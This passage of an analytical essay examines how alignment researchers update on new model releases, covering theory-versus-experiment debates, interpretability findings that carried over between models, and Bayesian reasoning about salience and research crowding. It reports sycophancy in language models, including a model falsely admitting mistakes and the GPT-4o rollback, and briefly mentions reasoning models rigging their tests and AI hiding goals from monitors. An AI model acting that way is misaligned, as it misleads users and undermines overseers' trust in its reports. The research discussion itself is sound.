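His reasoning assumes that an experiment is worth more when its subject more closely resembles the systems researchers are worried about. If models keep getting closer to those systems, the same experiment is worth more on a 2026 model than it was on GPT-3. That is a reason to keep moving to newer models and to expect older results to go out of date. The argument also assumes that models approach those systems fairly gradually. If the last step changes how a model plans or what it can hide, experiments on models close to the dangerous systems will be less useful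 than they seem.

Christiano was answering a commenter who thought theoretical alignment was in a slump. The commenter recalled a common assumption from five years earlier that AGI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, which might also show people how to steer it. The commenter said companies had instead reached roughly human level through trial and error with more data and computing power. The commenter thought alignment would have to develop the same way, by asking narrow questions such as whether a monitor can tell from a model's written reasoning that the model is going wrong. Christiano replied that many theorists, himself included, had long thought language models could scale to AGI. He added that ARC's theoretical work has a clear use because ARC plans to apply its methods to language models.

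One commenter in the thread then claimed that nearly every science since the eighteenth century had grown out of trial and error guided by a narrow understanding. Others objected, citing general relativity, which Einstein worked out largely from theoretical principles, and the atomic bomb. Before anyone built a working reactor, physicists knew that a chain reaction grows once each fission causes more than one further fission on average. They couldn't calculate that average from first principles because it depended on things like impurities in the materials, so they had to measure it. But they knew from theory which number to measure and what value was dangerous. Alignment researchers have plenty of measurements, but they haven't agreed on a number of this kind.

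One participant thought none of this helped, because experimenting on superintelligence means building the thing that kills us. They still preferred theory, though they considered it very hard and expected that it probably wouldn't work. The usual answer is that researchers can experiment on weaker systems first and apply the results to stronger ones, but Ruthenis disputed that premise.

### Steinhardt's reference points

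Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had proposed a compromise in early 2022, before ChatGPT. He argued that larger models differ from smaller ones in kind as well as in degree. GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, for instance, had come from scale without anyone designing it. People who simply extend current trends will miss changes like this. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, therefore recommended several reference points, or anchors, for predicting future AI:

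- Current systems are the obvious starting point, but they don't show abilities that have yet to appear.
- Humans can do things that current models can't, which suggests what later models might learn. However, the comparison tempts people to assume that AI will resemble us in other ways too.
- Thought experiments, such as asking what a perfect optimiser would do, can reveal problems that no existing system has. They ignore most of what we know about neural networks and are poor at details.

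In one of his thought experiments, an AI learns mostly while people are using it, as a digital assistant might over a long period. Its behaviour might then depend less on its training than on whatever drives it happened to have. This could happen suddenly, because learning during use is much faster than training. Experiments on a chatbot that starts afresh with each conversation would not have revealed the problem.

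Steinhardt put numbers on his opinions in *Anchor weights for ML*. The shares below are his weights divided by their total.

| Reference point | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current machine-learning systems | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems, such as brains, organisations and ecosystems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution, the economy, humans and three smaller ones | 1.7 | 16% |

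He thought someone could reasonably reverse the two-to-one ratio between current systems and thought experiments, but that five to one was indefensible in either direction. He suspected that many people were at least that one-sided. He gave humans only 0.3, about 3 percent of the total, because they are a single example, though Ruthenis's argument relies almost entirely on that example.

A commenter found it hard to give such weights without a specific question, since future AI will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. The criticism is fair, because current models might deserve most of the weight on whether RLHF encourages flattery and very little on whether a superhuman AI would hide its goals. Steinhardt agreed that it was better to discuss specific disagreements, but defended the list as a quick way to reveal them.

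Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) describes Stanford research that found much of the apparent suddenness of new abilities comes from how researchers score answers. If a model must get ten symbols right to answer correctly, and has the same independent chance of getting each one right, then at 50 percent per symbol it gets 0.1 percent of answers right. At 80 percent it gets 11 percent, and at 95 percent it gets 60 percent. The underlying skill improves steadily while the score for whole answers rises sharply. A researcher who measures individual symbols could see the change coming. But the change is still abrupt for users, who need the whole answer, and nobody can apply the better measure to an ability they haven't thought of.

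In the outline of his series *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt predicted that some important failures won't be present in any existing system and might appear too quickly for researchers to wait for them. But he also thought well-chosen experiments on current systems can teach us a lot about later ones. One of his examples was inputs designed to fool a neural network. Researchers discovered these in 2013, and as far as he knew, they still affected every kind of network nine years and several major changes later. He also pointed to biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Some colleagues thought such simple organisms could teach them little, but the work led to discoveries that also hold for humans.

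A reader replied that those biologists already knew a good deal about humans. Aliens who had only seen bacteria might predict that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two. Alignment researchers are closer to the aliens' position because they have no superintelligence to compare their models with, though they can at least compare one generation of models with the next.

### Did language models refute the old predictions?

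If current models are evidence about future systems, they should sometimes show that earlier predictions were wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 had shown this about MIRI's predictions. (He is a different person from Peter Barnett.) People had long made a simpler version of this argument, saying that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values, whereas GPT-4 understands them quite well. MIRI usually answered that it had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and feared that the superintelligence wouldn't care about them.

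Matthew Barnett accepted that answer but thought it left out a third problem. An AI has to understand human values and care about them, but somebody also has to specify those values in a form that people can inspect and use, such as a function that rates how good any outcome is. Barnett quoted MIRI's Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk a year later, Soares said the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, was a fairly realistic picture of AI. But anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett concluded that specifying values was easier than MIRI had said, and that MIRI should be somewhat more optimistic, even if getting an AI to care about them remained unsolved.

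Soares replied that the hard part had always been finding a concept of value that stays good when a superintelligence pursues it as hard as it can, rather than knowing what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. Ordinary people can't directly write down such a concept either, so matching their judgement isn't enough. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said he didn't expect the next models, if trained only on text up to 1990, to invent the kind of indirect solution that alignment theorists have proposed, such as having the AI work out what people would want after careful reflection.

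MIRI's Rob Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early, but denied that they had ever thought this would solve a major part of alignment. He asked how, concretely, it would help. One participant suggested making systems "think out loud" in text that people can read, about a year before o1 made such monitoring a practical possibility. Bensinger agreed that language models opened up new directions, including this one, which MIRI had explored itself, but he didn't think it solved the problem. Another reply in MIRI's defence was that the success of deep learning was bad news overall, because it is so opaque, and that language models were only a small improvement on that.

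A year later Barnett apologised for careless wording and restated his point more simply. He wrote that around 2015 people commonly feared an AI would follow a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. A reviewer of the debate thought the whole community had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023, many members after GPT-3, and that some people were reluctant to admit it.

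Barnett was right that useful judgement about everyday values arrived well before superintelligence, and researchers can build on it. Anthropic's written principles for Claude, for example, rely on the model already understanding words like "harmful". But the problem of machines taking instructions too literally has partly returned in reasoning models that rig their tests. These models can usually understand that nobody wanted this, which supports MIRI's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it.

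Some researchers have drawn stronger conclusions than Barnett. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that models come out of their initial training on human text with a fairly innate understanding of human values. He left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. He also argued that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. He thought current models were more aligned than he had expected. Both are extrapolating from models that people could still mostly check, and Leike and Greenblatt distrust that extrapolation.

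### What carried over from older models

Three lines of research have lasted long enough to show what happens to results when models change. In each, a basic finding survived, but researchers had to redo something important. This is a lenient test, because all three lines stayed active enough to leave a record, nearly all the models were transformers, and people could check the results at every stage.

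The earliest attempts to explain how transformers work used toy models. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic studied transformers with at most two layers, which were simple enough to analyse almost completely. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, components that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a text mentions "Ajeya Cotra" once, an induction head makes "Cotra" more likely the next time "Ajeya" appears.

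A year later, Olsson and colleagues looked for the toy models' induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, and found them across the whole range of sizes. The heads formed early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text. They suggested that induction heads might account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt, but they had strong causal evidence only for small models. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt tested this claim on 12 language models by disabling different components, and it didn't hold. Learning from examples, especially in the larger models, depended mainly on other components, which represent the task that the examples demonstrate.

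Sparse autoencoders scaled up further in less time. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used one to split the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 parts, called features, most of which people could interpret. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted up to 34 million features. Many were meaningful, including some related to deception and security flaws.

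Scaling up also left more features dead, meaning they never became active. About 2 percent were dead in the version with a million features, compared with about 65 percent in the version with 34 million. The method also missed things that the model knew. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. At OpenAI, Leo Gao, who had written about scaling and alignment in 2021, led a similar project on GPT-4 with 16 million features. When the team replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

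In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests that weren't in their training data. Probes built on the autoencoder's features did worse, and training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, although other groups continued to work on the method. It did find readable features in large models, so scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Researchers had taken readability as a sign of usefulness, and they could have compared autoencoders with a simpler method much earlier.

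Linear probes, the simpler method, have a longer record. Alain and Bengio described them in 2016 in work on image classifiers, and OpenAI was still using them to monitor its own agents in 2026. Researchers had to train new probes for each network, but the procedure stayed much the same as the networks changed from classifying images to writing software.

Sycophancy is the best case for studying faults in current models. GPT-2's copied summaries were an early sign of it in 2019. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user on more than 90 percent of questions about philosophy and about language research. The next year, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants from several companies. When a user questioned its answers,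 Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions. Sharma's team traced part of the problem to human judgements, because people sometimes preferred a convincing, flattering answer to a correct one.

This diagnosis was still useful two years later, but it hadn't prevented the fault. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests didn't cover sycophancy, so it had to add one that did. The finding had held from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, across six years and an enormous increase in scale.

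## When is following a new model a response to evidence, and when to salience?

Findings on one generation of models have often held for the next, so a new release can be a good reason to change plans. How good a reason depends largely on how well researchers could have predicted what the new model would do. A model that does what everyone expected should hardly change anyone's beliefs, however striking it is to use. It may still justify new projects if it lets people run experiments that were impossible before.

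### How far a release should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the right size for a change of belief. Take the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence came in, multiply it by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divide by the overall probability of seeing it. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and P(H|E) for the probability of H given E:

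P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose that in early 2020 a researcher gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that advanced AI will grow out of language models. The researcher thinks a result like GPT-3 has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it's false. (All these numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 possible futures, the hypothesis is true in 300, and 240 of those contain the result. It is false in the other 700, and 210 of those contain the result. The hypothesis is therefore true in 240 of the 450 futures that contain the result, so when GPT-3 appears, the researcher's belief should rise from 0.3 to about 0.53.

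A colleague also starts at 0.3 but has followed the scaling trends, and expects bigger models to keep improving whether or not they lead to advanced AI. For the colleague, the result has a probability of 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.85 if it's false. It occurs in 285 of the 300 futures where the hypothesis is true and 595 of the 700 where it's false, so the colleague's belief should rise only to 285/880, or about 0.32. The new model therefore gives the colleague almost no reason to rethink a research plan, even though it gives the first person good reason to do so.

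Under the formula, a piece of evidence can multiply a belief by at most 1/P(E), so less surprising evidence can raise it by less. The colleague thought the result 88 percent likely, so it could not have justified a belief above 0.34.

Surprising evidence should change a belief only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. In these terms, Thane Ruthenis argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that a well-behaved chatbot is about equally likely whether or not AGI would be dangerous. If both probabilities are 0.5, the chatbot's good behaviour is as hard to predict as a coin toss, but observing it should not change a belief about whether AGI would be dangerous.

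### Changes of mind that nobody should expect

The first researcher also has to be willing to lower their belief. If OpenAI had trained a huge model and it had performed poorly, that would have been one of the 550 futures without the result. The hypothesis is true in only 60 of those, so the researcher's belief should have fallen to 0.11. The average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.45 × 0.53 + 0.55 × 0.11, or 0.3, which is the same as the starting belief.

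Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this from the rules of probability. Before people see the evidence, they must expect their confidence afterwards to equal, on average, their confidence now. If they strongly expect a result, seeing it can raise their belief only slightly, and not seeing it must lower their belief by much more. A flop would have lowered the colleague's belief from 0.3 to about 0.13.

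Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the witch trials of his day in 1631. In those trials, fear counted as proof of guilt, and so did calm, because witches were thought to pretend. Anyone watching a single trial would see only one of these inferences, which is why, according to Yudkowsky, scientists write down their predictions in advance. By the same rule, people who take an impressive model as a sign that AGI is close have to take an unimpressive one as a sign that it's further off.

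Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to model releases in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (May 2023). He describes a familiar pattern in which a company releases a new model, people play with it, and many of them become much more worried about AI. This makes sense if the model was better than they expected, but nobody should be able to predict that the next release will make them much more worried again.

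Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. They will probably become more worried when GPT-6 comes out, and there's nothing wrong with that, because the likely rise from 42 to 50 is small and the less likely fall to 10 is large. The mistake would be to say 18 percent today because GPT-6 is far away and hard to picture, then jump to 50 when it turns out to be as smart as they expected.

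Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 percent. Together, these implied that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8 percent once such AI existed. On reflection, he expected to be far more worried than that, so he decided that 5 percent was too low. He also gives a rule that researchers can apply before the next release: there should never be more than a 1-in-*x* chance that their probability for a claim will later grow *x*-fold. A researcher who puts some risk at 1 percent should think there is less than a 50 percent chance that they will ever put it at 2 percent.

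A long series of small moves in one direction can still be reasonable. One reader of the essay described someone who thinks AI could stall in any given year, but that it would be disastrous if it never did. That person should become slightly more worried with each year that passes without a stall. So alignment researchers who grew more interested in language models after each release may have been reasoning well, if the steps were small or the releases surprising.

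### Why an expected model can feel like news

People rarely do this arithmetic. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember, but other factors also affect memory.

In one of their experiments, students listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some heard the names of 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others heard the names of 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 99 students said whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 students wrote down the names they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. The students seem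 to have judged by how easily they remembered the names instead of counting them. In a similar experiment, on the position of letters in words, offering money for accuracy made no difference.

ChatGPT was a very famous name. Someone judging in 2023 how fast AI was moving could recall dozens of their own conversations with it, but perhaps only one half-remembered graph from the InstructGPT paper, though the two systems were nearly the same. The experiment can't show that this kind of salience changed anyone's research, because students guessing at a list of names have far less time and far less at stake than a scientist choosing a project.

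Carlsmith writes that he had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still startled when he tried the new ones. In April 2023 he saw a study in which 25 AI characters lived in a small simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But months earlier a friend had told him that AI agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had agreed. The study only gave him a picture of information he already had.

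He doesn't conclude that people should ignore such feelings. Soldiers may know the casualty figures before they leave home and still learn something at the front. But a passenger who is afraid of flying shouldn't think a crash is more likely just because they know they'll be terrified on board. If a new model jolts you, your old estimate may have been too low, or your new one may be too high. You can't tell which from the feeling alone, but a forecast written before the release would help.

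### Work that a release makes possible

A third reason for changing projects involves no change of belief. Someone may now be able to do an experiment they have wanted to do for years.

The value of a project is roughly the chance that its subject will matter multiplied by the chance that the project will succeed. Suppose a researcher thinks language models have a 30 percent chance of mattering, and an alignment experiment on GPT-2 has a 2 percent chance of teaching anyone something useful, because the model is too weak to follow instructions. The experiment's value is 0.006. A project in agent foundations, with a 70 percent chance of mattering and a 3 percent chance of success, has a value of 0.021, so the researcher chooses that. If a stronger model then raises the experiment's chance of success to 20 percent, the experiment's value rises to 0.06, and the researcher should switch, while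 still thinking that advanced AI will probably come from somewhere else.

Some of the people who built GPT-3 wanted it partly because they had already chosen their research and lacked a model capable enough for it. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book quoted in *What just happened?*, Geoffrey Irving recalls that his colleagues at OpenAI struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions, then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". Cotra's proposal for practising on GPT-3 also rested mainly on what had become possible.

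Feasibility is easy to misuse as an excuse for switching. A researcher who gives language models only a 0.05 chance of mattering gets 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, from the same experiment and should stay with agent foundations. Ignoring the chance of mattering and choosing by feasibility alone produces the streetlight effect, which means looking where looking is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. If both researchers switch, an observer can't tell them apart without asking what chance of mattering each gave language models.

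### What happens when everyone moves at once

Switching to a new topic can be right for the first researcher who does it and wrong for the hundredth. Suppose the topic contains one important result, and each person working on it has an independent 5 percent chance of finding it. With 10 people, the chance that somebody succeeds is 40 percent, and an eleventh person adds 3 percentage points. If 100 more people notice the topic on the same day and all join, the chance rises to 99.6 percent, an average gain of only 0.6 points per person. The last of them adds about 0.02 points. One more person would add 3 points to an old topic with 10 people and the same odds, so the last arrival would have done better there unless the new result were about 160 times as valuable.

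Real research topics have more than one result to find, and researchers working on the same topic help each other. The first people to work on chains of thought probably benefited when others built tests and published models, so a few extra researchers can make a new topic more rewarding. Crowding becomes a problem later, when people are mostly repeating each other's experiments.

Releases make crowding worse because everyone gets the same news at the same time and can't see the others' plans until the papers appear, often a year later. Andy Jones faced little risk of this when he dropped everything to work on AI safety after GPT-3, since he found nobody else doing the same. The risk was more serious for researchers in 2024, when 370 safety papers came out.

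Crowding can also leave the field's work badly divided even when every researcher has updated correctly. If they all assign language models a probability of 0.53 and each works on the likelier route, nobody prepares for the alternative, which still has a probability of 0.47.

### Four checks on a release

Evidence, salience and feasibility should leave different traces, which gives four questions to ask about any release.

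| Question | If evidence moved people | If salience moved people | If feasibility moved people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone forecast what the model could do? | They move little if the forecast was good | They move anyway | They move anyway |
| Does the new work match what the release revealed? | Closely | Loosely: anything about the new model will do | It matches what the model made possible |
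| Did people with early access move earlier? | Yes, when they saw the results | No, they move when the public notices | Yes, when they could use the model |
| Do disappointing releases move priorities back? | Yes, by as much as the model fell short of forecasts | They follow the public mood, even if the model was on trend | No, the older models are still there to use |

Researchers should write down what a release revealed before checking whether a project responds to it, because almost any project will seem to match if they decide afterwards. GPT-3 showed that a model can contain knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers, and Cotra's sandwiching experiments addressed exactly that problem. A researcher who had read the InstructGPT paper but took up the same work only after ChatGPT would struggle to name the discovery that prompted the move.

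Early movers are informative only about what they could see early. *What just happened?* reports that Dario Amodei circulated a long private document around 2018 arguing that more computing power would keep producing better AI. At DeepMind, by contrast, almost nobody except co-founder Shane Legg sympathised with Jan Leike's similar view in 2019. Amodei held his view two years before GPT-3, so public excitement about that model can't explain it. But he went on to lead the effort to build GPT-3, so he is a cause of the release as well as an early observer. OpenAI's staff also had ChatGPT to themselves for a time, but they still greatly underestimated how many people would use it, since early access to the model didn't let them see the public's reaction.

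### How well scaling trends forecast GPT-3

In 2020, OpenAI's scaling laws made it possible to predict how a larger model's loss, its error in predicting text, would fall. They were much less useful for predicting what the model would be able to do. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) explains that lower loss goes with greater usefulness on average, but that it's largely impossible to predict when a particular skill will appear. Across the 202 tasks in one large collection of tests, performance improved gradually with scale on some, improved suddenly on others, and stayed level or got worse on still others.

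Addition is the standard example of an ability that improves abruptly with scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of three-digit sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. The paper compares predicting a specific ability to forecasting the temperature on a given day, which is harder than forecasting a season's average. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 got every two-digit sum right but only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit ones.

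Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring, as the Stanford research on emergent abilities found. If each digit has the same independent chance of being right, those three scores correspond to per-digit accuracy of less than 22 percent, then 43 percent, then 93 percent. Accuracy still rises steeply by this measure, but less suddenly.

In 2020, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* sorted the published results for eight models of different sizes into 11 kinds of task and plotted them against each model's loss. Performance on most kinds of task improved at a similar and fairly steady rate. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and a set of logic questions that people had written specifically to fool language models. The analysis treats the jumps in arithmetic and unscrambling mainly as a sign that these are narrow tricks, which a model can apply reliably once it starts to learn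 them. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* later tested such forecasts against the results of real models and similarly found that overall scores were moderately predictable from computing power. Performance on individual tasks was less predictable, though forecasts still did better than chance.

Someone who trusted the scaling trends in early 2020 could have expected GPT-3 to be much better than GPT-2 across the board, but not that it would learn to add. Its ability to add was more surprising than its steady general improvement, but it was weaker evidence about where advanced AI would come from, because a language model might pick up a narrow skill whether or not such models lead any further.

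Few did, and the trends were harder to read then than they look now. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that at an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, one person said the growth in capabilities "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Yet the participants also found it remarkable that so much had come from making the model and its training data bigger. A reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled that between 2018 and 2021 some people had used a trend to argue that progress would have to stall unless AGI arrived first. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. The true doubling time turned out to be closer to 6 to 10 months. A researcher who believed the faster figure in 2020 had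 reason to expect both GPT-3 and a stall soon after it.

Reasoning models were harder to foresee. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that when OpenAI demonstrated o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024, its test results were well beyond what people expected. By the first check, those results were a better reason to rethink than any of ChatGPT's abilities.

### GPT-5 and the swings of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the first reaction was mostly disappointment. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a summary of posts on X, records that some people pushed back their AGI forecasts and a few talked about the end of progress from training on ever more text. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* argues that the disappointed people had hoped for the wrong thing. OpenAI had already released most of the improvements since GPT-4 one at a time, so anyone who wanted another leap like the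 one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was bound to be let down. The release contained little that was unexpected, good or bad.

Ryan Greenblatt's response is an example of careful updating. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15 percent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 percent to 45 percent. He moved his forecast back because he had thought progress in 2025 might be much faster than it turned out to be, even though it was faster than the historical trend. The length of software task that models could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically.

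A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. Greenblatt answered on Redwood Research's blog that most of his change of mind didn't come from GPT-5. He had used its release as an occasion to write up what he had learned over the year. This makes it hard to judge researchers by their timing, because a change of mind that comes a week after a release may rest on months of other evidence.

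Other people's forecasts moved in the same direction. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus changed their expected date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. He found technical reasons for the change. Training on maths and code hadn't made models much better at messier jobs, such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' gains seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and companies lacked the chips to keep extending that time at the same rate. Findings like these should lengthen a forecast, though Wiblin wasn't confident in the explanation.

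In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, after trying the latest ones, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with most of the reversal in mood about AI. As far as he could tell, none of the obstacles that pessimists had pointed to in the autumn had seen any progress. He also notes that GPT-5 was on the existing capabilities trend, and that progress in late 2025 was at least as fast as it had ever been. In his view, moods about AI have swung since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". *The Perception Gap* drew a similar lesson from GPT-5 and warned people concerned about AI risk not to let the release cycle distract them.

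Swings in a forecast don't by themselves prove that anyone reasoned badly. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay worked out the limits for a good reasoner whose forecast moves between 20 and 30 percent. The probability of a rise from 20 to 30 is at most two-thirds, and of a fall back to 20 at most seven-eighths, so ten rounds of rising and falling should happen less than once in 200 times. But the probability of a single rise, fall and second rise can be as high as 39 percent. One year of changing forecasts is well within these limits, though several more like it would be suspicious.

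Beliefs did move back after a disappointing release, though many people's moved further than the model justified. It's much less clear that research priorities did. If AGI is further away, slow theoretical work becomes more attractive, so we would expect people to return to subjects like agent foundations, but nobody seems to have checked whether they did. Safety's share of conference papers kept rising in 2026, but the first deadline came only weeks after GPT-5, when most of that work must already have been under way. The gloom lasted about four months, less time than most projects take.

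A small change in forecasts may not have called for new projects anyway. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, a reply to the pessimists, agrees with Greenblatt that the exact date of AGI makes little difference to what people should do, whereas a big jump in the chance of upheaval within a few years can matter a lot. After GPT-5, researchers could still download R1 and read its chains of thought, so those who studied reasoning models for the experiments they allowed had no reason to stop. A fairer test would be a disappointment that lasted a year or two, which the field never had between GPT-3 and the end of 2026.
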